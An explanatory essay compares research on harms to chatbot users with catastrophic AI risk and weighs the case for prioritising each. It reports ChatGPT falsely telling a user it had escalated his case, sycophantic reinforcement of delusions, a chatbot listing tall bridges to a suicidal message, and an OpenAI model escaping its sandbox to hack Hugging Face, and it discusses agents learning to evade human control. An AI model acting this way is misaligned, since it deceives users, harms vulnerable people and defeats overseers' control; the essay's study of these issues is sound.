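# Harms to individual AI users and catastrophic AI risks: how each is identified, ranked and measured, and whether one research programme can cover both

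## The two kinds of harm and how research on them came to be divided

Research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) includes two bodies of work that have developed largely separately. One concerns harm to people who talk with chatbots. They can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, sink into delusions that its replies reinforce, or get a harmful answer during a suicidal crisis. The other concerns rare events that could kill or injure many people, such as a biological attack prepared with a model's help, a large cyberattack, or a loss of human control over an AI system. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which deserves attention first and whether one research programme can cover both.

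### Two cases

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from outside Toronto with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. He came to believe this while talking with ChatGPT for over 300 hours in 21 days, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times report. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) adds that ChatGPT generated false assurances that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI, its developer. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the whole transcript, found their answers largely generic or beside the point.

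Brooks began to doubt the belief when nobody he had contacted replied, and he gave it up after putting the claims to a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini. In an account carried by WAER (2026), he recalls shame and suicidal thoughts. He is now in therapy, and *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he is also suing OpenAI.

In the second case, a person with no laboratory training asks a chatbot how to make a biological weapon, follows the instructions, succeeds at the laboratory work and makes a great many people ill. People have asked such questions, but the rest of the case is a projection. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, relays a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT such questions around the summer of 2025, most of them about poisons. Biology and terrorism experts who later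 read the exchanges judged some of the answers accurate, and the instructions suited the skills of a high-school student. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers credible threats to law enforcement. Neither Pearl nor The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, a second account of the investigation, reports that any of these users made or released anything.

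Brooks was harmed by his own conversation, whereas the novice's victims would be strangers who had never used the chatbot. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction among harmful uses of AI. Its example of misuse against others is a user who plans a biological attack, and its example of harm to the user is someone who relies on an empathetic model for mental health support and so delays seeing a professional. Some users may raise the concerns of both fields. Mint's *Woman sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT fuelled ex-boyfriend’s stalking behaviour after breakup* describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and so enabled him to stalk her. She also alleges that OpenAI failed to act although an internal safety flag had classed his activity under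 "mass-casualty weapons".

The two kinds of harm also differ in timing. Brooks's delusion built up over three weeks, during which someone could have intervened. A support agent could have escalated his messages, and Adler says OpenAI already had classifiers (automatic detectors) able to identify that ChatGPT was over-validating him. An attack might take a long time to prepare, but most of the harm would come at once, probably after the best chances to prevent it had passed.

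Comparing how often such things happen requires separating severity from prevalence. Severity is how bad a harm is for those it reaches. Prevalence is the share of users or conversations in which a harm, or a warning sign of it, appears in a given period. GeekWeek's *Uwierzył, że chatbot to bóg. ChatGPT oskarżony o pogłębienie psychozy* reports OpenAI's estimate that around a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that contain clear signs of possible suicidal intent. Many of them would have been suicidal without a chatbot, and the estimate does not measure whether the replies helped or hurt them. In October 2025 OpenAI published a similar estimate that around 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. Both estimates count warning signs, and GeekWeek notes that researchers still lack reliable data on the scale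 of the danger. For delusional spirals like Brooks's, Nolan could cite only a tally of at least 17 reported cases that same month. For the novice, one can count the requests, but an attack that has not happened has no prevalence, so somebody must estimate its probability.

### Interaction harm

An interaction harm is a harm to a person that arises through conversation with an AI system, often over many exchanges, rather than from one output alone. Ibrahim and colleagues use the term this way. Their examples are inappropriate parasocial relationships (one-sided attachments, like those people form with celebrities), social manipulation, and overreliance on a model's judgement. They contrast these with toxic language or factual errors, which a reader can spot in a single reply.

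They distinguish two ways in which a conversation can go wrong even though each reply seems acceptable on its own. In a compositional harm, each reply looks benign but the repetition causes harm. Calling a user's idea promising once is polite, but repeating that praise across 300 hours can be harmful to a man who already thinks his idea could bring down the internet. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, partly blamed Brooks's case on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

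In an emergent harm, the troubling behaviour appears only after several turns. A model that claims no feelings in its first reply may profess love in its two-hundredth. ChatGPT's false reports to Brooks that it had escalated his case seem to be an example, since they came after he realised that the chatbot was reinforcing his delusion. A tester who checked only opening replies would have missed them.

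Chat logs from other users contain both patterns. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, using a language model to label each message against a list of 28 codes. More than a third of the chatbot's messages attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, which is the compositional pattern. Messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient were much more common in longer conversations, which fits the emergent pattern, although the paper cautions that such messages could be a cause or a result of the conversations' length. The labels are also imperfect, and on a sample that humans checked, the model agreed with the human majority 77.9 per cent of the time. Because the researchers selected people who had come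 to harm, the logs can't show how common any of this is among ordinary users. The harm can be severe, as one of the 19 died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes very large losses. Writers set very different thresholds for how large the losses must be, so a claim about catastrophic risk means little unless it states its threshold.

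California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, sets one of the lower thresholds for a catastrophe, at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (California State Assembly analysis of the late amendments; enacted text on Counsel Stack). An earlier version of the bill set the number of people at 100, according to another Assembly analysis. New York's legislature also chose 100 people or $1 billion for what it called "critical harm" in the bill it passed in June 2025, according to Kiowa County Press. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, proposes that developers be strictly liable for 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much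 higher threshold of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A biological attack that left 60 people seriously ill would count as a catastrophe under California's law but fall far below OpenAI's threshold.

A less obvious difference is the period over which losses are counted. SB 53 requires a single incident, while the Future of Life Institute would count losses per event or over any 12 months. Read literally, the institute's wording could cover 100 suicides across a year if a court found that one model had caused them. So whether harm to chatbot users can count as a catastrophe depends partly on how the definition is worded. In most usage it cannot, because "catastrophe" implies one event with many victims.

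### Threat models, evaluations and proxies

Researchers on the catastrophic side cannot study an attack that has not happened, so they usually begin with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI capability could lead to a specified harm. In the novice's case, the steps might be that someone wants to cause mass harm, an AI model gives them usable instructions despite its safeguards, they carry out the laboratory work, and the product works and reaches its victims. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four steps has a one-in-ten chance given the ones before it. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then one in 10,000. If an AI model raises the chance of a single step to one in two, the overall chance becomes five in 10,000, which is still small but five times higher. This is why researchers focus on the one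 or two steps that a model could change.

They test those steps with capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when testers push it to its best performance. Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has the choice. ChatGPT could presumably have explained to Brooks that his formula was worthless, so the main problem was its propensity rather than its capability. In the novice's case, capability matters first, because a model that knows too little biology can't help an attacker however readily it complies.

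Both fields also depend on proxies, which researchers measure when they cannot measure a harm directly. On the catastrophic side, a common proxy is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than with the tools they had before. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer. Such tasks don't test hands-on laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested it in a randomised trial, in which people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks at the bench. Researchers must still infer from such results how much a model would help someone carry out an attack.

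Research on chatbot users also relies on proxies for harm. A count of flattering replies is a proxy for damage to the person who reads them, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that one can label a reply friendly or empathetic without learning whether it fostered an unhealthy dependence. They would accept such a label as a proxy only after experiments with people had established the link. Because the harm to users exists, researchers can in principle look for it by following users over time, which they cannot do with the novice's hypothetical victims.

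### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor names

Writers on AI have often described the division as one between near-term and long-term issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that these labels combine four separate choices, each a matter of degree. The table shows where the two cases fall on each.

| Dimension | The user with the delusion | The novice with the weapon |
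|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: current AI systems, or much more advanced ones | Current: ChatGPT as it stood in May 2025 | Current for the requests and the answers; more capable models would probably raise the risk |
| Impacts: effects on society now, or far in the future | Now: serious distress within three weeks | Possibly soon, with effects that could last for years |
| Certainty: well-understood problems, or speculative ones | The harm has occurred; its frequency and the chatbot's share in causing it are unclear | The requests have occurred; the attack is a projection |
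| Extremity: effects at any scale, or only very large ones | One person at a time, up to and including death | Many people at once |

The cases differ little on the two dimensions that concern time. The Decoder reports that OpenAI rated its own GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards, though the company lowered the rating that autumn. When Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote, a chatbot that could tutor a novice in biology would have been a future technology. The cases now differ in certainty and extremity, which Prunkl and Whittlestone treat as motives for choosing a subject, not as matters of timing. They suggest that the tension between certainty and extremity may be a central driver of the whole divide, because the problems with the largest possible effects tend to be the least certain, and a researcher who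 insists on solid evidence will gradually turn to other problems.

The temporal labels can obscure what people disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone's example is an exchange over superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more able than any human. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on their arriving soon. The two actually disagreed about how important and tractable it is to work on the problem today.

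The labels "near-term" and "long-term" also leave no obvious place for slow effects of present-day systems. Moore and colleagues cite one survey in which 24 per cent of American adults reported using chatbots for mental health, and another in which 52 per cent of American teenagers reported regular use of AI for companionship. If habits like these change how people seek help or form friendships, the full effect may take decades to show, even though the technology causing it already exists.

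### How the division arose

The split predates today's chatbots. Prunkl and Whittlestone trace it through papers of the late 2010s. In 2018 Seth Baum contrasted "presentists", who wanted attention to go to existing AI, with "futurists", who worried about radically transformative AI, and a year later Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described two seemingly separate communities. People on the near-term side called the other side's fears overblown and a distraction from real problems, while some on the long-term side thought their own subject was far more important than anything else. The near-term examples of that period were data privacy, algorithmic bias, self-driving car accidents and autonomous weapons. Emotional dependence and delusion were not among them, so research on chatbot users became part of the dispute only later.

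Two open letters made the dispute widely known in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics of the March letter, including the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and overlooked the harm deployed systems were already doing.

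Harm to chatbot users reached the courts in 2024, when the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, the company whose chatbot he had used. Moore and colleagues report that the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT, later received wide coverage, and that seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 included allegations of dependency, delusion and suicide. They add that 42 state attorneys general wrote a letter that December demanding safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs. In another lawsuit in July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had turned a manic episode into a weeks-long delusion and pushed him to attempt suicide, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*. OpenAI responded that it trains the model to recognise distress and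 guide people towards real-world support. Research has followed the cases, and *DelusionEval* (2026), a paper on measuring delusion-linked behaviour in chatbots, cites a growing clinical literature on psychiatric harm and sustained chatbot use.

A real incident now bears on catastrophic risk as well. The Decoder reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation, though a break-in at one company is far less serious than mass casualties.

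## The case for putting catastrophic risks first

Many people who work on AI safety treat catastrophic risk as the centre of their subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that they tend to describe the field's goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems, and consider this a mistake. The case for the priority has four premises:

1. The possible losses are so large that even a small probability of them outweighs many smaller harms.
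2. Some of the losses are permanent, so nobody can learn from them by failing first, and safeguards must exist before the first event.
3. Harm to users produces complaints, lawsuits and press coverage, which push companies to act. A disaster that has not happened produces none of these.
4. AI capabilities are rising so fast that time lost now may be impossible to make up.

The first two premises are more than twenty years old, while the fourth rests mostly on statements from 2026. The conclusion is about where the next researcher or dollar should go, so someone who accepts it can still want people to work on harm to users.

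### Magnitude

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early and influential version of this argument in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). He describes the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly each would fare) and its probability. A chatbot user's suicide is already near the top of the scale for intensity, since Bostrom counts death as a "terminal" outcome for one person, but extinction is far wider in scope. He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Such an event would affect everyone alive, and the loss is greater still for anyone who cares about future generations.

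The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause within the next hundred years at one in six, and argues that reducing it should be a major global priority. People who build AI are now making similar claims about their own technology. In a January essay reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also advises the US government, writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that most people could die if humanity permanently lost control of a superintelligence.

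One objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Christiano puts the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and he says that these figures express his beliefs and do not come from a model. Bostrom answers that decision-makers have nothing better to go on. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people at the time could not rule the disaster out. His argument is a good reason to check for danger before acting, but it is less help in ranking fields of research, because someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 and someone who puts it at 15 per cent can both appeal to it and still disagree about what to do first.

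Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, any estimate holds only for an assumed set of choices, which makes the risk even harder to estimate. But being able to change the risk also gives people more reason to work on it. Bostrom considers a risk more serious, other things equal, if our actions can change its probability.

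A second objection is that even if the probabilities are correct, they shouldn't simply be multiplied by the size of the loss. If a large enough loss can make up for any probability, however small, a sufficiently extravagant story can justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises in return to save a quadrillion lives by magic. You are almost sure he is lying, but however low you set the odds, he can raise the number of lives until multiplying the two justifies handing over the wallet.

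The usual reply is that the probabilities here are not tiny. Christiano's 4 per cent chance in one year is well above the chance of a house fire, which people insure against. A sceptic can answer that the relevant figure is the chance that a particular project averts the disaster. A project that removed one thousandth of Christiano's 4 per cent would have a one in 25,000 chance of doing so, and aviation regulators act on smaller chances than that. But some projects help only if a long series of speculative assumptions holds, and their chance of averting the disaster might be one in many billions. Their expected benefit could be large only if an enormous number of future people were counted, and there the objection seems right. The premise is much safer when its defenders count people now alive and use probabilities they can give reasons for.

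Bostrom proposed maxipok, the principle that people who care equally about all times should make reducing existential risk their sole priority. Some who share his concern for the long-term future think this goes too far. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that the principle would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, an assumption that Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls Dichotomy. If futures vary more smoothly in value, people can also improve the long run in ways unrelated to survival. On this view, existential risk may still matter a great deal, but it should not be the sole priority.

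Most of what AI companies call catastrophic falls short of existential risk. A biological attack that killed 10,000 people would meet OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths, but humanity would recover from it. Its expected harm therefore isn't multiplied by the astronomical number of future lives that extinction would prevent. Comparing it with harm to users means weighing the probability and size of each, and either could come out larger. The events of 2026 may have given people grounds to revise the probability of the worst case, but they didn't settle how large it is.

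### Irreversibility

People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by living through them and changing their habits afterwards. Bostrom argues that this approach cannot work for existential risks, because an existential catastrophe leaves no opportunity to learn from it. Tom Chivers makes the same point in his Spectator review of Ord's book. The alternative is to anticipate threats and pay for prevention before anyone has seen the harm. OpenAI accepted this principle in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), writing that, given the possibility of existential risk, "we can't just be reactive".

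OpenAI later wrote a version of this into its rules. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company prepares in advance for capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Allan Brooks's delusion would not meet the last criterion because it was neither sudden nor permanent. A user's suicide would meet it, since death is irremediable, but a single death is far below the framework's threshold for severity.

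Both kinds of harm can be irreversible, but society survives a suicide and can change the chatbot afterwards. It would also survive an attack that killed 10,000 people, and could learn from it. The second premise therefore strictly covers only extinction, permanent loss of control and similar outcomes. For smaller catastrophes, the reason to act early is simply that too many people would die in the first one.

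A critic can also point out that smaller failures usually come first. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* relied on this when it proposed releasing weaker systems and learning from them to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". Even Bostrom allows that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the risk of large ones. OpenAI seems to have learned in a similar way from its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access, and it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

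This kind of learning works only if failures grow gradually enough for people to respond between them. Christiano fears they may not. He thinks algorithms could improve more within six months of AI fully taking over AI research than they have in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. Old safeguards might also stop working. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, meaning a level of ability that triggers stronger requirements.

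The year's incidents neither strengthen nor weaken the central claim of this premise. OpenAI could investigate the July break-in and tighten its controls afterwards, so it is poor evidence about a failure that nobody could recover from.

### Missing feedback

Bostrom suggests that people may find it hard to take existential disasters seriously enough because they have never witnessed one. He adds that protection against them is a global public good, which markets tend to undersupply because everyone benefits whether or not they pay.

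He wrote long before today's chatbots and drew no comparison with harm to their users, but companies have reasons of their own to reduce that harm. Bereaved families have sued chatbot companies, state attorneys general have written to them, and newspapers have covered the deaths, so a company that makes its chatbot less sycophantic reduces its own legal exposure. If it delays a model to lower the risk of a global disaster, however, it bears the cost itself and shares the benefit with everyone, including its competitors. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards.

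If the third premise is true, it matters even to someone who thinks the two kinds of harm are equally bad, because an extra researcher should achieve more on harms that lawsuits aren't already helping to reduce.

However, the feedback from harmed users is weaker than the premise implies. Brooks complained to OpenAI, with little effect. Users delighted with a flattering chatbot have no reason to complain, and a lawsuit over a death can't help the person who died.

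Catastrophic risk also produces some feedback. Legislators in California and New York passed bills on it before any catastrophe had occurred. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, quotes Amodei describing a subtler pressure. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in.

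This is the only one of the four premises that events in 2026 weakened. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* records the public criticism that followed the July break-in, and OpenAI tightened its controls. A near miss can evidently create some of the pressure that was assumed to be absent. But that incident involved AI agents that attack computers. The premise still looks strong for biological weapons, where the press has covered users' questions but there has been no comparable incident.

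### Urgency

Safety research takes time, so work that begins once dangerous systems exist may finish too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He argues that political institutions move far more slowly.

The most worrying route to faster progress is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In Christiano's account, AI first takes over AI research completely. OpenAI has predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Each improvement then supplies more and better automated researchers, perhaps quickly enough to outweigh diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Meanwhile, developers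 train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, so the agents may learn to undermine human control and hide what they have done if that earns more reward. Rapid progress would make this problem harder to solve and a failure more harmful. Christiano calls the evidence on how strong the feedback loop would be "very uncertain".

Amodei's statements became more urgent during the year. In January he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its own successor, in an essay passage quoted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling on developers to slow capability growth so that risk prevention could keep up. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports his estimate that within six to twelve months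 a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those in the July break-in, could take over the entire internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would meet even OpenAI's high threshold for a catastrophe. OpenAI was more guarded that month, and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes its view that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

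The events of 2026 strengthened this premise more than any other, though people interpret them differently. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objected to descriptions of the July agents as "rogue". In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, she said the AI had been directed to do the task and blamed faulty reward functions. Her diagnosis is closer to Christiano's than the dispute over wording suggests, since he also worries about agents trained to pursue a reward.

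Fast progress in AI does not by itself show that delaying research on catastrophic risks would do more harm than delaying research on chatbot harms. People would also be hurt during a year without research on chatbot harms. Someone defending the fourth premise has to reply that this research can resume the next year, whereas people might never regain control over AI once they lose it. That reply depends on the second premise, so anyone who doubts that loss of control would be permanent has less reason to accept that research on catastrophic risks is more urgent.

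### The companies' interest in the argument

Many of the warnings that catastrophic risk is urgent come from companies that sell AI. Warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to endanger civilisation also advertises the product. Quartz observed that Amodei's January essay reads partly as a "positioning statement". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* discussed his September essay alongside Anthropic's confidential draft filing for a public share offering. Infobae, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic sought a valuation of $2 trillion.

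Infobae also points out that Amodei did not promise to slow down alone. The only step Anthropic would take by itself was to admit independent evaluators, who could publish their findings without its editorial control. Limiting the pace of progress would require an agreement among competitors, and the US government would have to grant an antitrust exemption for it. This exemption could improve safety, but it could also benefit the established companies. Amodei acknowledges that his warnings have brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture, or trying to shape regulation for a company's own benefit.

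However, Bostrom published the general argument in 2002, 13 years before OpenAI was founded, and some of its supporters now oppose what AI companies are doing. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and faults the company for joining the race. OpenAI also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which would be an expensive choice if the warnings were only marketing.

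A commercial motive is a reason to give a forecast less weight until outsiders can check it, though it does not make the forecast false. Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board himself, says that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This concern applies mainly to the fourth premise, because OpenAI's 18 months and Amodei's six to twelve months are forecasts by interested parties. It applies little to the arguments from magnitude and irreversibility, which anyone can assess without trusting a company. Some critics go further and argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm that companies' products already do.

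## The case for putting present harms to users first

People who want harms to users to come first disagree about how dangerous future AI will be. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, a critic of the 2023 pause letter, calls claims of existential risk overblown. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, accepts in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that the technology is dangerous, and demands that companies answer for harm already done as well as prevent future harm. People can therefore put users first without dismissing catastrophic risk. Supporters of this priority cite what society owes people whom chatbots have already hurt, the quality of the evidence, and the number of people who use chatbots. They also argue that a company's treatment of its users shows whether it can handle greater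 dangers, and that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from those users.

### The duty to people already harmed

Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were real teenagers whose parents went to court, while the people a novice might harm with AI's help are hypothetical. When the pause letter appeared, Margaret Mitchell, who had led ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

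This kind of duty does not come from calculating expected losses. A doctor who comes across an injured person helps without first working out whether an hour of vaccine research would save more lives. The duty is also stronger for whoever caused the injury, so if ChatGPT reinforced Allan Brooks's delusion, OpenAI owes him more than a stranger does.

This duty is harder to turn into a research priority. Research that begins today cannot help Raine. It can only help people who will use chatbots later, and nobody can identify them yet, just as nobody can identify the victims of a future attack. For a funder who has injured nobody, the argument for putting users first therefore rests mostly on certainty, because some users will almost certainly come to harm if nothing changes, while the attack may never happen.

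### Testing the claims, and the problem of selection

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who studied Brooks's transcript, argues in an October 2025 New York Times essay (reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*) that present harms should come first because they are more certain. He says people can already observe and measure harm to mental health, but not dangers such as AI systems that deceive humans. The July 2026 break-in has since weakened this contrast between present harms and loss of control, but not between present harms and biological attacks.

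*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a test of the kind Adler has in mind. Jared Moore, who later led the study of delusional chat logs, and his colleagues defined what good therapy requires, such as not enabling suicidal thoughts. They then sent commercial chatbots simulated messages from people in difficulty. The chatbots did significantly worse than human therapists and responded appropriately to suicidal thinking only 80 per cent of the time. One message mentioned a lost job and asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres. OpenAI's GPT-4o expressed sympathy and named three bridges. If a developer says it has fixed this, its critics can check by sending the same messages to the new model.

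Such a test shows what a chatbot does, but not what happens to the person using it. The most serious difficulty for the argument here is selection. Distressed people may seek out chatbots, so heavy users could be in worse mental health than other people even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

Some evidence suggests that many users did not come to chatbots looking for emotional support. Mills Rodrigo reports interviews with nine people who had been through delusional spirals, over half of whom had first used a chatbot for practical work. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 accounts of such spirals, and its founder, Etienne Brisson, says only about 5 per cent began with someone seeking therapy. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei uses the term "relational drift" for the process in which people use a chatbot for other things and the conversation gradually turns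 personal. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also questions the common assumption that people deliberately turn to AI for emotional support.

This evidence answers only part of the objection. Someone who opens a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet may already be lonely or unwell, and the Human Line Project hears only from people who choose to contact it. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Chandra and colleagues that even a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion when a chatbot is sycophantic. If the proof's assumptions are realistic, prior illness isn't necessary, but the proof can't show how often healthy people are affected.

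A user's existing illness and the chatbot may also both contribute to the harm. One of the papers on the chat logs suggests that a person may start a delusion and the chatbot may then keep it going. A company can be responsible for making an illness worse even if it did not cause it. The possibility that distressed people seek out chatbots is therefore a strong objection to estimates of how many people chatbots have harmed, but a weak excuse for treating those users badly. If they do seek out chatbots, companies have more reason to prepare for them.

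Leibowicz and Saltz (2026), in *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health*, think companies will sometimes have to act before the evidence is conclusive. They warn that disputes over evidence could let companies put off accountability until the damage is egregious, and they hope to avoid repeating the mistakes made with social media. People who worry about catastrophe also ask society to act before there is proof, so the two sides disagree more about how much evidence is enough than about this principle.

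### Rare harms among very many users

According to Mills Rodrigo, OpenAI reports over 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google claims over 750 million active users for Gemini. Many people use both, but the number who use at least one chatbot probably exceeds a billion. At that scale, even a very rare harm affects many people. If ChatGPT seriously harmed one in 100,000 of its weekly users (an invented figure), it would harm 9,000 people in a week.

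The same scale makes the harm difficult to detect. If one user in 10,000 would have had a mental health crisis that week anyway, that is 90,000 crises among ChatGPT's users. Neither counting crises nor collecting tragic stories could separate those from the 9,000 that ChatGPT caused.

The benefits to users also multiply. Leibowicz and Saltz note that a chatbot may be someone's only source of mental health support, because professional care can be expensive or unavailable. Mills Rodrigo cites a US government study in which 40 per cent of adolescents who had a major depressive episode in 2023 received no treatment. An article from UT Austin lists round-the-clock emotional support and the development of social skills among the benefits of AI companions. However, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, calls the evidence that companions relieve loneliness "mixed" and points to several suicides.

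Making chatbots more cautious could hurt people. Leibowicz and Saltz argue that a chatbot that refused all talk of mental health could leave users without support in a crisis and miss the chance to direct them to help. Adler mentions a 35-year-old man who killed himself after OpenAI shut down a ChatGPT persona he had called his "beloved". The possible benefits of these conversations make it harder to argue for banning them, but strengthen the case for research, because someone has to find out which responses help and which make matters worse.

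### Harm from systems that work as designed

An AI system can harm a user without malfunctioning. Ifländer and colleagues propose the term "affective safety" for risks that exist, or take the form they do, because humans have emotions. They call a system affectively unsafe if it causes harm by inferring, optimising for or influencing people's emotional states, even in normal use.

On this view, the harm begins in training. Developers commonly ask human raters to judge a model's replies, then train the model to produce replies that score well. Raters tend to reward warmth and agreement, so the model learns both. But they judge replies one at a time and don't see how three weeks of warmth and agreement affect a person. The result is a compositional harm, one that builds up over many replies, so tests of single replies miss it.

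The paper groups the resulting harms into three types. The most unusual is "affective self-alienation", in which a person's emotional reactions gradually come to reflect the system's influence instead of their own history and values. The second type, relational harm, includes one-sided attachment and a loss of tolerance for the friction of human relationships. It can also affect people who have never used the chatbot, such as a husband whose wife becomes less willing to make up after an argument because her chatbot keeps telling her she was right. The third is bias, as when a system repeatedly misreads Black people as angry.

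This account explains well why a company could pass its own tests and still harm its users, but it weakens the claim that present harms are easy to test. Ifländer and colleagues count an effect as harmful whether or not the person recognises it. They say users' own reports cannot be the only evidence, since someone whose feelings have changed may not notice the loss. That could well be true, but it makes a claim of self-alienation very hard to disprove. They acknowledge that suitable measures do not yet exist and call for tests that follow many turns of conversation. Some of their evidence is narrower than it sounds, because figures they describe as documenting effects "at scale" appear to come from the 19 people in Moore's study.

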